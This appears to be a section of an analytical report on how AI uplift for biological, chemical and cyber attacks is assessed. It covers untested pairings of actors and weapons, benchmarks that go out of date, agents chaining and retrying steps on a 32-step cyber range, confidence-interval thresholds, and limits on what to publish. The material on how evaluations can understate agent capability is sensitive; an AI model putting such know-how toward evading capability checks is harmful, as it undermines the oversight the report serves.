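Some evidence suggests that adaptation has limits. According to CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, terrorist groups usually adopt technology that is already on sale, in wide use or proven by others. The Islamic State relied on social media and encrypted messaging, and in 2023 the Pakistan-based group Lashkar-e-Taiba used a drone to drop one of its members into Punjab. An analyst who follows ordinary products and crime should therefore get some warning. But capable AI is now an ordinary product too, so these groups could adopt it in the same way.

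### The lone actor with a virus

*The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (Hersman and Nelson, 2026) argues that the field has drawn too narrow a lesson, concentrating on lone actors at the expense of states and terrorist groups. The paper opens with a scene from 2023, when the former UN weapons inspector Rocco Casagrande took a dozen test tubes to a building next to the White House to show officials how a chatbot might help someone cause a pandemic.

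They also object to using viruses as a stand-in for other weapons. Chemical weapons, explosives and biological agents that don't spread from person to person each involve different technical steps, so testing for one provides little information about the others. Some companies publish tests of whether their models could help cause a pandemic but give no details about chemical or explosive attacks. Bengio and colleagues likewise found that AI risk assessments often cover only the most serious dangers, such as pandemics, and leave out chemical weapons and toxins.

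This is partly a matter of convenience, since a researcher can recruit undergraduates for a laboratory trial but not a state weapons programme. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that data on how states use AI are often classified, and that researchers who study weapons development risk breaking national security laws or treaties. Analysts leave out steps for similar reasons. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) lists three potentially high-impact biological capabilities that it did not assess because of limits in its methods, including autonomous research by AI and the use of language models together with specialised biological tools. Both of these would probably matter more to a capable group than to a novice.

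An analyst can find gaps in testing by drawing a grid with actors down the side and weapons across the top, then marking each combination that somebody has tested. The risk in an empty cell is unknown, but it is easy to treat it as zero when ranking by expected harm. A study of viruses alone, for example, would have missed the uplift that Amazon's study found for radiological weapons.

Defenders of the narrow focus have several replies. Righetti, who analysed the lone actor with a virus, calls it just one narrow pathway and says that anthrax and state programmes need separate analyses. Choosing one pathway let him be specific. A pandemic could also do far more damage than most other attacks, and a company's safeguards are better suited to stopping an anonymous customer than a government that can build its own model. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that sophisticated actors may find it easier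 to do the work themselves than to get a model to do it, at least until AI exceeds human ability or automates attacks on a large scale.

Mauroni, by contrast, challenges anyone to name an existing terrorist group with such ambitions. He also asks why Russia or North Korea would need AI to design a new weapon when older agents would work.

These replies justify studying the lone actor first, but not neglecting almost everyone else. Hersman and Nelson are less persuasive when they warn that someone exploring a chemical attack today may be rehearsing for a biological one, because they give no example. They propose partnerships in which staff with security clearances combine governments' intelligence about attackers with companies' knowledge of models and suspicious users. Mauroni doubts that this will ever happen.

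### Results that go out of date

Murray and colleagues built their cyber estimates on benchmarks partly because an uplift study describes one model and soon becomes obsolete. But one of their two benchmarks, Cybench, also became obsolete quickly. They published in December 2025, and by July 2026 *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* had ruled it out as an indicator because the best models solved about 93 percent of it.

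A test result can become outdated even if nobody releases a new model. Barnett and Thiergart describe a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 percent of a set of software flaws. Other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71 percent at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. On AISI's practice network The Last Ones, raising the computing budget tenfold improved models' results by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off. A statement that a model "cannot" do something should therefore specify the supporting software and computing budget used in the test.

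Several kinds of event should prompt a new analysis:

| Event | What the analyst should redo |
|---|---|
| Models start to pass a test that they used to fail | The estimate for that step, with a harder test |
| Better software or cheaper computing improves an old model | Tests of models that had seemed safe |
| An open-weight model catches up with a restricted one | Assumptions about who has access |
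| A real attack takes an unlisted route | The list of pathways |
| A new law, supplier or automated laboratory changes a physical barrier | The estimate for that step, and the search for the next bottleneck |
| A forecast misses by more than its stated margin | The model that produced it |

These events can go unnoticed, so each finding should also have an expiry date. At the pace the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete more than doubles in six months and grows almost sixfold in a year. A result from the previous autumn may therefore describe much weaker attackers than today's.

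Waiting for an early sign of danger is risky too. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a dangerous ability may appear at the same time as its warning sign, or after it but before the next scheduled test.

The method remains useful after its scores go out of date, because the list of steps usually lasts longer. A biological attack still requires acquiring, producing and releasing an agent, so an analyst can keep those steps and update the scores. This works less well for cyberattacks, where joining the steps together did not stay difficult for long.

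### When AI does the whole job

Scores on separate steps can overstate or understate how well an AI agent would carry out the whole chain. Gemini 3 Pro could do most of the hard steps but couldn't combine them. An agent that recovers from its mistakes, on the other hand, can do much better than its step scores suggest. If an agent has an 80 percent chance of passing each of 32 steps and gets one attempt at each, it has a 0.08 percent chance of finishing. If it can recognise a failure and try each step up to three times, its chance of passing each step rises to 99.2 percent and its chance of finishing rises to 77 percent. These figures assume that the failures are unrelated and that nobody interrupts the agent. In both cases, the agent would score 80 percent on a test that allowed one attempt per step.

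An agent can also learn during the task. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a model might look safe because it narrowly fails every component test, yet still learn what it needs while working.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes that developers strengthen safeguards when a model can complete The Last Ones, a 32-step test, with the computing budget and number of runs fixed in advance. Average progress would have been a poor guide to whether a model could finish. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average but finished none of its ten runs. GPT-5.5, released two months later, averaged 22 steps and finished two or three runs, depending on the source.

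The proposed rule can be triggered by a single lucky run, which it is meant to ignore. It applies only if the lower end of the confidence interval for the completion rate is above zero, but with the type of interval the paper specifies, one success always puts the lower end above zero. For one success in ten runs, it is about 0.25 percent. If the rule required a lower end above 5 percent, triggering it would take three successes in ten. It is just as easy to read too much into failures, since ten in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to 31 percent.

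Bottleneck analysis still helps if the analyst treats the automated part as one step and tests it as a whole. The analyst then asks what the agent can't supply, such as materials, a way to get paid or people willing to cooperate. That list is still long for a biological weapon but short for some cyberattacks, where the number of attempts may depend more on money than on the number of attackers. At GPT-6.2 Astra's cost of $168 a run, $100,000 would buy about 600 attempts, regardless of how many people contributed the money.

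Evaluators can also record where failed runs stop. If eight out of ten failed runs stop at the same step, the agent has a bottleneck there, though perhaps not one that a human attacker would have. Defenders could concentrate on that step until a new model gets past it. If an agent needed nothing from anyone else and had no step where it usually failed, there would be little left to analyse except whether defenders could detect and stop it.

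### "Something else will still be the bottleneck"

Some step always limits a project, so the claim that a bottleneck remains is true whatever AI can do. When models pass virology tests, a sceptic can say that laboratory skill is still the bottleneck. If novices then finish the laboratory work, the sceptic can name materials, and after that release. The sceptic may be right each time, but if no result would change their mind, we can't use the claim to judge how dangerous AI has become. Harm can also grow a great deal while a bottleneck remains, as it did in the invented project when the limit on output moved from C to E.

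To make the claim testable, the sceptic has to name an actor, a step, a measurement and a date. Here are two examples, with thresholds chosen only for illustration:

- Hands-on skill limits novices. If researchers repeat the 153-person laboratory trial by the end of 2027 with the best models available, no more than 20 percent of the novices with AI will complete the core sequence. (In 2025, 5.2 percent did.)
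- Getting paid limits ransomware gangs. If break-ins double between 2026 and 2027, total ransom payments will rise by less than a quarter.

If 30 percent of the novices finish, the sceptic has to give up the first claim before he moves on to another obstacle.

People who predict a disaster "once AI is good enough" also need to say how good and by when. Otherwise, they can explain away every year without one by saying that AI isn't good enough yet.

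Some analysts already work this way. Righetti identifies three technical barriers to a lone actor's attack and proposes AI capabilities that could indicate when each is weakening. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to state what evidence would prove their conclusions wrong, whether they registered those conditions in advance, and how they expect models to perform in the near future.

Murray and colleagues want to register predictions about uplift studies before the results come in. One of their models also predicts that once AI solves nearly all of BountyBench, each ransomware group will carry out substantially more "double extortion" attacks, in which the group locks a victim's data and threatens to publish it. They expect the increase to be large enough for security companies to notice, but admit that AI and attack rates are changing at the same time, which makes it hard to attribute a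 rise to a particular level of AI ability.

The sceptic has some grounds for suspecting an unlisted obstacle. Specialists and forecasters all expected far more novices to finish the laboratory trial than did, so people do run into obstacles that experts underestimate. An analyst can assign a probability to such an obstacle instead of using the possibility to dismiss every result. Suppose she thinks there is a 50 percent chance of an unlisted obstacle that would stop nine teams in ten, and that a team would certainly succeed without it. If one test team succeeds, the probability that the obstacle exists drops to about 9 percent. An analyst can also set this kind of probability too high. In the first version of jefftk's cryonics estimate, the catch-all categories added up to a 75 percent chance of failing for "other reasons", which he later corrected.

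### How much to publish

A detailed map of bottlenecks could show an attacker where to spend time and money. Analysts therefore tend to publish the stages and the kinds of barrier but leave out the specifics. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes another precaution, in which researchers test harmless procedures that resemble the dangerous ones, such as making medicines or growing low-risk bacteria. The results are harder to interpret, because somebody has to judge how well each substitute represents the real task.

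Secrecy also makes the other errors harder to catch, because an outsider who can't see the steps can't notice that one is missing, that two fail for the same reason, or that the analyst has ignored an easier route. A company may have a commercial reason to prefer the reassuring answer. *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years, and Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests.

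As a compromise, *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that the developer omit sensitive details from its public report, give those details to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that body. The statement's value depends on what the reviewers could see. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out minimal, substantial and comprehensive levels of disclosure for several kinds of information, including training data and the developer's own test results. Fuller disclosure lets reviewers check more of the developer's claims but increases the risk of leaks. Developers can reduce that risk by providing the information on servers that cut off access after an agreed period.

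Even a reviewer with full access to a company's files might not know whether the company had tested the right threat, because the evidence about states and terrorist groups may be classified. This is another argument for the partnerships that Hersman and Nelson propose.

How much detail to publish also depends on whether defenders can act on it. Researchers can describe a software flaw once the company has fixed it, but a weakness in human biology can't be fixed in the same way, so biological details should usually stay with a small group. An analyst can still publish which actors and weapons she considered, how wide her estimates were and what would change her mind. Readers could then see, for example, that the analysis left out state programmes, without learning anything that would help such a programme succeed.
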